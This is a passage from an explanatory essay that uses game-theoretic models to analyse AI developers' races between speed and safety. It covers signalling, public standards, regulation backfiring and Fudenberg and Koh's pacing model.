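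Experiments have supported both sides. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found such agreements fragile, but in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) found that messages worked very well if players sent them before choosing. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's reasoning but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

Honest developers can still fail to agree if each prefers a different standard. Suppose each gets a payoff of 2 if both adopt its own standard, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they adopt different ones. If both announce their preferred standards at the same time, the announcements don't settle which one to adopt. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a rigid convention may then work better than talk, because bargaining can use up much of the gain from agreeing.

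A speaker who has some incentive to exaggerate may still be believable if the claim is vague. Farrell and Rabin explain a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with the example of a worker who wants her employer to think she is slightly abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do. The employer would discount any exact figure she gave. But if she can only claim to be in one of a few broad categories, the next category up may overstate her ability by more than she wants. A company that wants to look slightly more careful than it is may face the same problem. Its choice between promising "days" and "months" of testing could then be more informative than a promise of exactly eleven weeks.

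### Paying to be believed

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. A costly signal is an action that only some kinds of player would find worthwhile. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, able workers may use education to prove their ability if less able workers would find it too burdensome.

Suppose a developer in the stag hunt can first pay a visible cost, such as the expense of opening its work to outside auditors, and can still go fast afterwards. If it goes fast without paying, it gets at least 5. If it pays and then goes fast, it gets at most 7 minus the cost. Paying more than 2 therefore makes sense only for a developer that will be careful. If the rival understands this and is careful too, the developer gets 9 minus the cost. That is more than 5 if the cost is below 4, so a signal costing between 2 and 4 is both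 believable and worth sending.

Charness cites Sjaak Hurkens's theoretical result that an arbitrarily small cost can be enough, and suggests that mild discomfort about lying might count as one. Rosenstock worries that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. A startup, for example, may not be able to afford an audit that a large company could easily pay for.

A binding commitment changes the payoffs. Suppose that in the stag hunt, A signs a contract under which it loses 6 if it goes fast. A now gets 1 from speed and 9 from care if B is careful, and −1 from speed and 0 from care if B is fast, so A will be careful whatever B does. B can rely on this, and its best response is to be careful too. One company can therefore secure the good outcome by binding only itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same contract leaves A with 0, because B still gets 10 from speed and 9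 from care, and both companies would have to be bound to secure the good outcome.

### When everyone relies on the same figure

Some announcements are about facts, such as a report on how much testing a dangerous model needs. Morris and Shin studied players who want to choose the right level but also want to be close to the average choice. Each player's best action is

(1 − *r*) × (its estimate of the right level) + *r* × (the average action it expects)

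where *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much matching matters. Everyone sees a public signal, and each player also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and Morris and Shin write α for the public signal's precision and β for that of each private signal.

Suppose the right amount of testing is six months, but a published report gives an estimate of three. Developer A's own research gives an estimate of six. Let the two sources be equally precise, with α = β = 1, and let *r* = 0.5.

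1. If A cared only about the facts, it would give both sources equal weight and test for 4.5 months.
2. A also needs to guess what the others think. It knows that they have read the report, but it can't see their research, which it expects to point to 4.5 months on average. It therefore expects their estimates to average 3.75, halfway between 3 and 4.5.
3. The others are making similar guesses about their own rivals. A's estimate of what they think others think is about 3.4, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 3.
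4. Taking all these layers into account, A tests for 4 months.

In general, the weight on the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

This weight is 2/3 in the example, compared with 1/2 for a player who cares only about the facts. If the developers' research is right on average, the report's three-month error shortens average testing by two months instead of one and a half. With *r* = 0.9, the weight rises to 91% and A tests for less than 3.3 months, even though its best estimate of the right level is still 4.5 months.

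Morris and Shin note that players who put so little weight on their private information also have less reason to gather it. A developer that will end up near the published figure anyway gains little from its own research into how much testing is enough. Neglecting private information does more harm to anyone who cares about the industry's average, because independent private errors tend to cancel out while the error in the published figure doesn't. With ten developers and equally precise signals, the average would be most accurate if each developer put only 1/11 of the weight on the published figure.

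Morris and Shin judge the result by how close actions come to the right level. By this measure, a more precise public signal can do harm, but only if *r* is above 0.5 and private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal. The required ratio depends on *r*, and eight is its minimum.

Svensson (2005), a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result supports transparency because the harmful cases are so unusual. It also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is better than no public signal. In the example, the report reduces the expected squared error by 44%.

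Svensson is right about these cases, but a report can still do harm under Morris and Shin's formula. With *r* = 0.75, making the report more precise does harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as each developer's own research. But the developers would do better with no report if it is less than half as precise as their own research.

Another limitation of Morris and Shin's model is that matching has no value to the group, since one player's gain from it is another's loss. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, analyse a wider class of cases. They find that complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information, so the average action varies more. To judge whether this is a problem, they compare how closely players align their actions with the degree of alignment that would be best for the group. If developers match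 one another only to protect their place in a race, Morris and Shin's worry applies. Under the weakest-link rule, care that others don't match is wasted, so relying heavily on a shared figure may be sensible.

The effect reverses with strategic substitutes. Morris and Shin show that players then rely too much on private information because they want to act differently from the others.

### How public information brings back several outcomes

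According to research that Morris and Shin summarise, a global game keeps its single outcome only if private information is accurate enough compared with public information.

In the earlier example, mutual care was worth 1 and speed was worth a guaranteed *x*. With only private estimates, both developers went fast when *x* was about 0.6. Now suppose a public report puts *x* at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1, and each developer's private information is equally accurate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two patterns of behaviour are stable. In one, each developer is careful unless its best estimate of *x* is close to 1. In the other, each goes fast unless its best estimate is close to 0. If the private information is ten times as accurate, with a standard error of 0.01, the only stable pattern is for each developer to go fast when its best estimate is above about 0.46.

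Because of the report, a developer with an unusually high estimate expects its rival's estimate to be closer to 0.6, so the chain of worry doesn't start. The report makes mutual care possible, but it doesn't determine which of the two patterns the developers will follow. To reach mutual care, they would need a further reason to expect care from each other, such as a focal point.

### Floors and ceilings

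An announced safety standard is a floor if companies stay at or above it, and a ceiling if they don't go beyond it. In Morris and Shin's model, developers above and below the published figure both move towards it. With no report, a developer that estimates six months from its own research tests for six months, and one that estimates one month tests for one. After the three-month report, they test for 4 and about 2.3 months. Whether the report raises or lowers standards depends on what the companies would have done without it.

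When safety efforts combine, the outcome also depends on how they combine. In the earlier example, two developers would want 4 and 6 units of care if left to themselves. An industry body now announces a standard of 3 units each.

Under the weakest-link rule, any common level up to 4 is stable, and a standard in that range keeps developers from going either below or above it. A standard of 5 would fail because A won't go that high.

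Under total effort, the standard doesn't hold. B's 3 units already supply most of the care A wants, so A cuts its own, and B ends up providing everything, as it would have without a standard.

The standard is most likely to be a floor but not a ceiling in the case between these extremes, where either company could cause a disaster independently. Each company's extra care still lowers the total risk, so a company with a lot to lose may go beyond the standard. However, it has less reason to do so if customers and regulators can see only whether it meets the standard, because a company that tests for six months then looks the same to them as one that tests for three.

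An early low figure can persist even if nobody thinks it is right. Under the weakest-link rule, both developers may prefer 4 to the announced 3, and each may know that the other does too. But as long as each expects the other to provide 3, providing 4 takes more effort and achieves nothing. Private agreement that the standard is too low doesn't change this. A new public announcement might change it if both developers hear it and expect each other to follow it, as happened with Susan's announcement in the restaurant example.

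Overreaction to a public signal is a weaker explanation for lasting low standards. In Morris and Shin's model, a developer that saw the average choice could work out the right level. If the report's figure is 3 and the average choice is 4, the developers' research must average 6, and everyone would move to 6 if the average choice were public. Overreaction would keep standards low only if developers couldn't see how much care others were taking, which may be true of testing inside AI laboratories.

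### What a signal comes to mean

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signalling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and methods are likely to benefit society. These include publishing principles, agreeing to independent audits, and doing anything else that outsiders can see.

One is fakeability, or how easy it is to send the signal when what it is supposed to show isn't true. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, and a slow gazelle can't easily copy it. But a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. A statement of ethical principles is closer to the frog's colours. Rosenstock notes that its writers may be completely sincere and it may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. She treats cost and resistance to faking as two ways of describing the same thing, since both make a signal unattractive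 to companies that don't mean it.

Context also affects what a signal means. A company that publishes a good result on one safety measure but omits poor results on related measures says nothing false, but it misleads readers who assume the summary is fair. Rosenstock adds that results can gain undeserved credibility by passing through academic or government channels. Employees, customers, rivals and regulators may read the same announcement differently. For instance, a pledge to match the industry's standard could reassure a regulator but lead rivals to conclude that they needn't do more.

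Signals also change meaning over time, often because people respond to the rewards attached to them. Rosenstock gives the example of a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If passing a safety test brings customers or lighter regulation, companies will work on passing the test, and a pass will gradually become weaker evidence of safety. A standard that began as a good sign of care could become the most that companies do, even if its wording stays the same.

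Rosenstock thinks small deceptions are the most likely to survive, especially when terms are loosely defined. A shop that sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5 will be caught and distrusted, but one that sells by the "bushel" can shrink the bushel a little each year. Similarly, a pledge of "appropriate" testing is easier to weaken later because it is vague, though the vagueness may make it easier to believe at first.

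## Theory: models of developers who trade safety for speed

The payoffs in the earlier examples were invented. Several researchers have instead derived payoffs from a description of the race, in which skimping on safety makes a developer faster or its product stronger but makes a disaster more likely. Their models differ on some basic points, including whether an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous.

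### When the winner's safety is all that counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

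If two teams have *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, so that each minds losing as much as a disaster, the outcome depends on what they know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its safety is now 10 points lower, an average loss of 5 points. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay fully safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

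If both capabilities are public and one team leads by 0.3, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.8, the trailing team can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the risk is worth taking because it otherwise gets nothing. To keep its lead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A quarter of the time, the lead is larger than 1 and the leader can be fully safe, but the average risk over all possible leads is 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%.

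Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the first example, halving it lowers the risk from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public.

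Announcements about capability may do harm even where announcements about care would do good. For example, a developer that publishes a benchmark score just behind the leader's gives the leader a reason to hurry.

In the two-team example without information, one team's care encourages the other's. A team with a more careful rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from winning with an unsafe system, and it becomes more careful too. But its response is smaller than its rival's change, so there is only one equilibrium level of care, and no announcement can move the teams to a better one. When capabilities are public, extra care by the leader can instead tempt the trailing team to take a gamble it would otherwise have declined.

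*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) extends the study of information to races between states. Each side divides its resources between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If the logic of the earlier model carries over, news about a rival's capability should matter mainly because it reveals the gap between the two sides. The leader would relax if the gap were large, while both sides would hurry if it were small.

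### Racing among imitators

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, dropped the assumption that developers calculate their best move. In their main simulations, a population of 100 virtual developers race in pairs, and those that earn less tend to copy those that earn more. A race takes a number of rounds and ends in a prize. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster, at speed *s*, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. (In this model *s* is speed and no longer safety.)

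If the prize is large and close, the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Let *s* = 1.5, and let two safe developers earn 1 each. A safe developer with an unsafe rival arrives second and gets almost nothing. The other payoffs depend on the danger.

| Risk of a setback | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Confidence in the rival that makes care the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | no confidence is enough |
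| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | no confidence is enough |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 18% |

When the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*, here 33%, both developers do better if both are unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. In the compliance zone, above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, safe play is better for everyone and also spreads through the population. In the dilemma zone between these two, everyone would prefer safety but unsafe play spreads.

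The payoffs imply another boundary inside the dilemma zone, at a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. Below it, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where only unsafe play is stable. Above it, they are in a stag hunt, where it is stable for both to play safe or for both to play unsafe, so reassurance between them can start to work. Unsafe play is still risk-dominant up to 78%, and safe play is risk-dominant beyond that. One developer's safe play makes safe play more worthwhile for the other when the risk is above 33%, and less worthwhile when it is below.

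The innovation zone exists because the model measures earnings per unit of time, so the same prize is worth more if developers reach it sooner. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but reach it in two thirds of the time. The zone would be smaller if reaching the prize sooner were worth less than the model assumes.

The simulated developers can also start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. This doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind and finishes second. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, this strategy resists unsafe rivals better than always playing safe does, if outsiders rarely catch unsafe conduct. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the same round-by-round payoffs with human players.

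Punishing all unsafe behavior would help in the dilemma zone but would suppress worthwhile risks in the innovation zone, and a regulator may not know which zone an industry is in. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who choose for themselves whether to commit to safety. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that breaks it loses speed, either because its partner accepts a loss to punish it or because an outside institution punishes it. A developer that never signed an agreement can race without penalty.

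In this model, developers willing to sign the pledge play safe only with other signatories. A developer that refuses to sign therefore doesn't get a careful rival to exploit, and one that signs and then cheats does get one but is penalized. Han and colleagues report that this produces more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere. The pledge depends on enforcement by a partner or institution that can see a breach and slow the offender down, and it is hard to think of anyone who could do that to a leading AI company today.

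### When the least careful developer sets the risk for all

In both models so far, a developer that loses the race has no further effect on safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that every developer ends up with a working product and that any of them can cause a catastrophe for everyone.

Each of *N* players chooses *x*, the amount of freedom it allows its technology. A higher *x* makes the product stronger but riskier. If the highest *x* in the group passes an unknown threshold, everyone gets −1. Otherwise, one player wins *π* and the rest get nothing. Player *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ^*α* divided by the sum of everyone's *x*^*α*, so a small advantage in strength matters more when *α* is larger.

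A player whose *x* is below the highest gains nothing from its restraint, because the highest *x* determines the danger. Restraint only lowers the player's own chance of winning, so it raises its *x* to match the highest. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), all players therefore choose the same *x*, even if they value winning very differently. The weakest-link rule applies here too, and care is a complement.

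Maximum recklessness is always stable. Whether any lower level is stable depends only on the player that values winning most, since it is the first to deviate. Polborn considers a case where the risk rises in proportion to *x*. With two rivals, *α* = 3, and a prize one tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the lowest stable risk of catastrophe is 6.7%. With *α* = 30 it is 42%, although both players would be far better off with almost no risk.

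A public standard could matter a lot here, because many levels of restraint may be stable and developers need a way to settle on one. If everyone expects the 6.7% level, nobody gains by departing from it. But an announced level of 2% would fail, however many developers endorsed it, because the most eager developer would exceed it. Polborn adds that if players move in sequence, only the best stable level remains, as Varian found for the weakest link.

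His most surprising result is that two rivals are the worst case. With five players instead of two, the lowest stable risk falls from 6.7% to 4.5%, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But this comparison keeps the keenest player's eagerness fixed. A real newcomer may be keener than anyone already in the race, which would make the standard worse.

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms,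 each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of extra resources changes at the same critical number of firms. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but in markets with few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms have room to spend on both speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris, care is a complement in this model too. If one firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a firm that merely promises to be slow still has a reason to hurry. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. The paper also suggests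 that this explains why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since rules that bind everyone relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

### How a low required standard can lower total safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum standard can reduce safety, even though anyone who already exceeds it can carry on as before.

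Their two players work in sequence and are not rivals. A general developer, G, builds a model and brings its safety to some level *g*. A specialist, D, then adapts the model for a use such as medicine and raises the safety of the finished product to *t*. Safer products earn more, and the two share the revenue. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra bit costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally, the payoffs in the simplest version are

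G: 0.5*t* − *g*²

D: 0.5*t* − (*t* − *g*)²

With no regulation, D adds 0.25 whatever G has done, because beyond that point extra safety costs more than D's half of the extra revenue. G adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is 0.5, and each player earns 0.188.

Now a regulator requires finished products to have a safety of at least 0.4. The market already delivers 0.5, so the requirement seems to change nothing. But G can reason as follows.

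1. If G adds 0.25 as before, D also adds 0.25, and the rule changes nothing.
2. If G adds nothing, D would like to add only 0.25. The rule forces it to add 0.4 or leave the market.
3. Adding 0.4 costs D 0.16 and earns it 0.20. That is a poor return, but better than leaving, so D complies.
4. G's revenue then falls by 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625. G comes out ahead and adds nothing.

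Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because the rule weakens G's reason to provide it. Before the rule, any safety that G left out was missing from the final product. The rule guarantees that D will make up most of the shortfall.

| Required safety | G adds | D adds | Total safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
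| 0.40 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for G's model, 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A requirement below 0.375 has no effect, because D would make up too little of the shortfall for G to gain. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the requirement lowers safety, with the largest drop, about a quarter, just above 0.375. Above 0.5 it raises safety, but D pays for nearly all of the improvement and is left with no profit.

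Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak requirement on D backfires however the players split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find that a weak requirement can backfire in a fuller version, where players invest in performance as well as safety, provided that investing in one doesn't make the other too expensive and both players would have invested in both without regulation. A requirement on G alone never backfires.

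In the last row of the table, a well-placed standard doubles safety, and both players earn a third more than without regulation. They couldn't reach this outcome by agreement, because once G had added 0.5, D would do better to add only 0.25, and G knows this in advance. Binding rules hold D to the higher contribution, so G can safely add 0.5, and both players would be willing to pay something for such rules.

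A low public benchmark lowers safety through this mechanism only when safety efforts add up, one party can cut back first, and another is obliged to fill the gap. A voluntary benchmark that nobody enforces gives G no guarantee that D will fill the gap, so in this model it changes nothing. It could lower safety if large customers refused to buy anything below it, because D would then be as firmly bound as by a law. For instance, an AI company might plausibly leave medical safety to the firms that build medical products on its model if it knew that hospitals would hold those firms to a fixed test.

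This danger disappears between rivals under the weakest-link rule, because no developer can make up for another's carelessness, although a low benchmark can still set low expectations. In the earlier total-effort example, a standard also led one developer to take less care, but the other had its own reasons to restore the total. D has a reason to do only what the rule requires.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

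The results depend heavily on how much worse a disaster is than losing the race. In the numerical example from Armstrong and colleagues the two are equally bad, while in Polborn's a disaster is much worse. If the prize in Polborn's example grows until losing looks about as bad as a catastrophe, the lowest stable risk for two rivals rises from 6.7% to 60%. With five rivals it rises to 71%, so two rivals are no longer the worst case. Much of the disagreement about competition may therefore depend on how developers see the prize. A developer that believes second place means ruin will take risks that look reckless to one that expects to make a decent living in second place.

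If a disaster harms only careless developers, a developer's own caution protects it even when its rivals are reckless. But caution is useless against a disaster that harms everyone, as in Polborn's model, once another developer has been less cautious. The imitation model assumes that setbacks are personal, but Han and colleagues report that its results still hold when setbacks are shared. This is probably because a safe developer in a short race against an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway, so a shared setback takes little from it.

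The models also differ in what players can see. Sanctions require someone to observe a breach, and G has to predict D's response. Observing a rival can also encourage delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can cause premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar, but that firms may instead hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. When they hold back for that reason, one firm's delay is probably a substitute for another's, since a firm gains little by waiting if everybody else is waiting too.

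None of these models can establish how dangerous the actual race is. Nobody has measured *α*, enmity or the chance of a setback, and a developer that puts the chance at 5% would place itself well inside Han's innovation zone, where racing is the right thing to do. The imitation model describes a large population whose members copy success, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and they plan ahead. RAND offers its own model of the race to AGI as a way to compare strategies and acknowledges that it doesn't capture the full complexity of present-day racing.

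The models are more useful for testing arguments. In Polborn's model, more competitors do not mean less safety, so that claim can't be true of all races. A record of release decisions could also contradict the models' predictions. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leading developer will shorten its testing when a rival gets close and lengthen it when the rival falls behind. Polborn's basic model predicts that all developers will be equally restrained, although he notes that those with much less interest in winning may hold back further if pushing the technology costs money.

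## Theory: when two rivals can hold back together, and what secrecy does

In most of the race models so far, each developer chooses its level of care once. But real companies can watch each other, slow down together, and speed up again if a rival cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this is enough for two profit-seeking firms to hold back without a government forcing them to.

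### A race against a moving threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. This risk depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

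Each firm earns profit at the rate

profit = exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

where *α* > *β* > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and both firms gain if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

The two patterns of behaviour that matter most are racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, two firms that are level with each other rise with the threshold at speed *g* and face no risk. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down or pause until the other catches up, and the two then pace together.

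### Three regions

The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, and it may grow as the firms move further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race.

When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β*. When both pace, profits grow at only *g* times that rate, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth. The hazard offsets this, because a chance of losing everything reduces the value of future profits, as a higher discount rate would. If the effective hazard is smaller than the extra growth, both firms would rather race, and pacing can't last.

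If the rival will race anyway, the leader loses the same profit to it whether or not the leader slows down. By slowing down, the leader therefore gives up only (1 − *g*)*α* in growth, and it will do so on its own only if the effective hazard is larger than this.

| Effective hazard | What is stable | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
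| Between the two | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

These results assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold, not to how they got there. The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other.

### Why one firm can't lead by example

The main example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses the numbers in the table, with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. Relative to its current rate of profit, each firm gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 from joint pacing and 1/(2 + 0.9) = 0.3448 from joint racing.

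Both firms are therefore 16% better off if they pace. The gain is small, even though the race is certain to end in disaster sooner or later, because the firms discount the future heavily and a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Now suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

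| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Never gets level | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Paces too | 0.3699 |
| Slows down, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |

(The 0.3699 is calculated from the paper's formula, and the paper gives the other two figures.) The leader gains from slowing down if its rival then paces, and loses if its rival keeps racing. This is a coordination problem, like the stag hunt. A rival that expects the leader to start racing again has good reason to race too, and a pause alone doesn't change what the rival expects.

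A firm level with its rival is in a weaker position, because slowing down makes its rival the leader without reducing the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that paced forever against a rival that raced forever would get a payoff of only 0.256.

Leading by example can still be worthwhile. The leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it gains on average from slowing down if there is more than a 17% chance that its rival will pace once the two are level. In the stag hunt at the start, a developer had to be 71% confident. The leader risks little here because it can see what its rival does and start racing again at once.

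### What secrecy does

Companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L*. Only after time *L* does a new model become visible to the rival and start earning profit and adding to the danger.

Suppose each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then races forever. A firm that cheats can race for a time *L* before its rival notices. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, or half of *L* in the example, which its rival can never close.

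The longer the lag, the more a rival can gain from cheating, so pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than some limit *L*\*.

The paper gives no value of *L*\* for its example, in which the hazard rises without limit, but its formula gives one for a constant hazard of 0.9. The value of cheating is then

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4*L*)

With no lag, this is 0.345, the same as joint racing. With a very long lag, it approaches 0.417, above the 0.400 from pacing. It equals 0.400 when exp(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, so *L*\* is about 0.61 units of time. The units have no fixed length in months or years, but in 0.61 units a cheat can raise its profit to 84% above what pacing would have given it. Pacing can therefore last despite a good deal of secrecy here.

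*L*\* depends heavily on the hazard. It is zero at a hazard of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.6. If the effective hazard is 1.0 or more, pacing can survive any lag, because no firm wants to move ahead of the threshold alone.

Pacing can be stable but hard to reach. Suppose two firms, neither ahead of the other, each choose between racing from the start and pacing until they see the other race. With a constant hazard of 0.9, we can calculate in the same way how confident a firm must be that its rival has chosen to pace.

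| Lag | Pacing while the rival races | Racing while the rival paces | Confidence needed to pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | any at all |
| 0.05 | 0.329 | 0.353 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.360 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.297 | 0.372 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.389 | 87% |
| 0.61 | 0.265 | 0.400 | certainty |

If a firm can respond the moment its rival races, it loses nothing by trying to pace. Once the response lag exceeds about 0.13, racing is risk-dominant, although pacing remains stable up to 0.61. Secrecy may therefore prevent cooperation at lags much shorter than those that make it impossible.

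Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator. In their model, this helps only if the rival learns what the evaluator sees. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a period ending on 16 March but came out on 19 May 2026, so a rival that relied on it would have been about two months behind.

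### Safety progress, patience and threats

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by holding back. With a constant hazard of 0.9, only racing is stable if *g* is below 0.1, both outcomes are stable between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is stable above 0.55. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. The firms then move into danger so slowly that the early part of the race is nearly safe.

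Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during the race, since patient firms give more weight to its later, more dangerous part. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change which outcomes are stable.

The threat of renewed racing can keep both firms pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a wider range of profit functions, under which the two firms may differ, with a hazard that never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Permanent pacing is then possible exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every level of capability they will reach. Both firms pace, but if either one stops, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

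However, with the original profit formula, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, 0.5 in the example. The threat can't make firms pace when they would both rather race. It also means that a single departure from pacing starts a permanent race. This is harmless in a model where firms never misread each other, but it would be dangerous between companies that have to judge each other's progress from benchmark scores and rumours.

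The best outcome for the firms may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms in the middle region can sometimes both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This takes them beyond the safety threshold, so they accept some risk of disaster in return for higher profits.

How long an agreement to slow down remains worthwhile also depends on how quickly the danger grows, which nobody knows for AI. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms prefer to wait for safety only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they race from the threshold, they pass this point after 0.12 units of time, and from then on both would rather keep racing. With the rising hazard in the paper's own example, they would still choose to wait at 0.3 above the threshold.

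### How far the result carries

The model has only two firms. Since the danger depends on the most capable firm, a third that refused to hold back could undo the restraint of the other two. More firms would also add to the pressure towards speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

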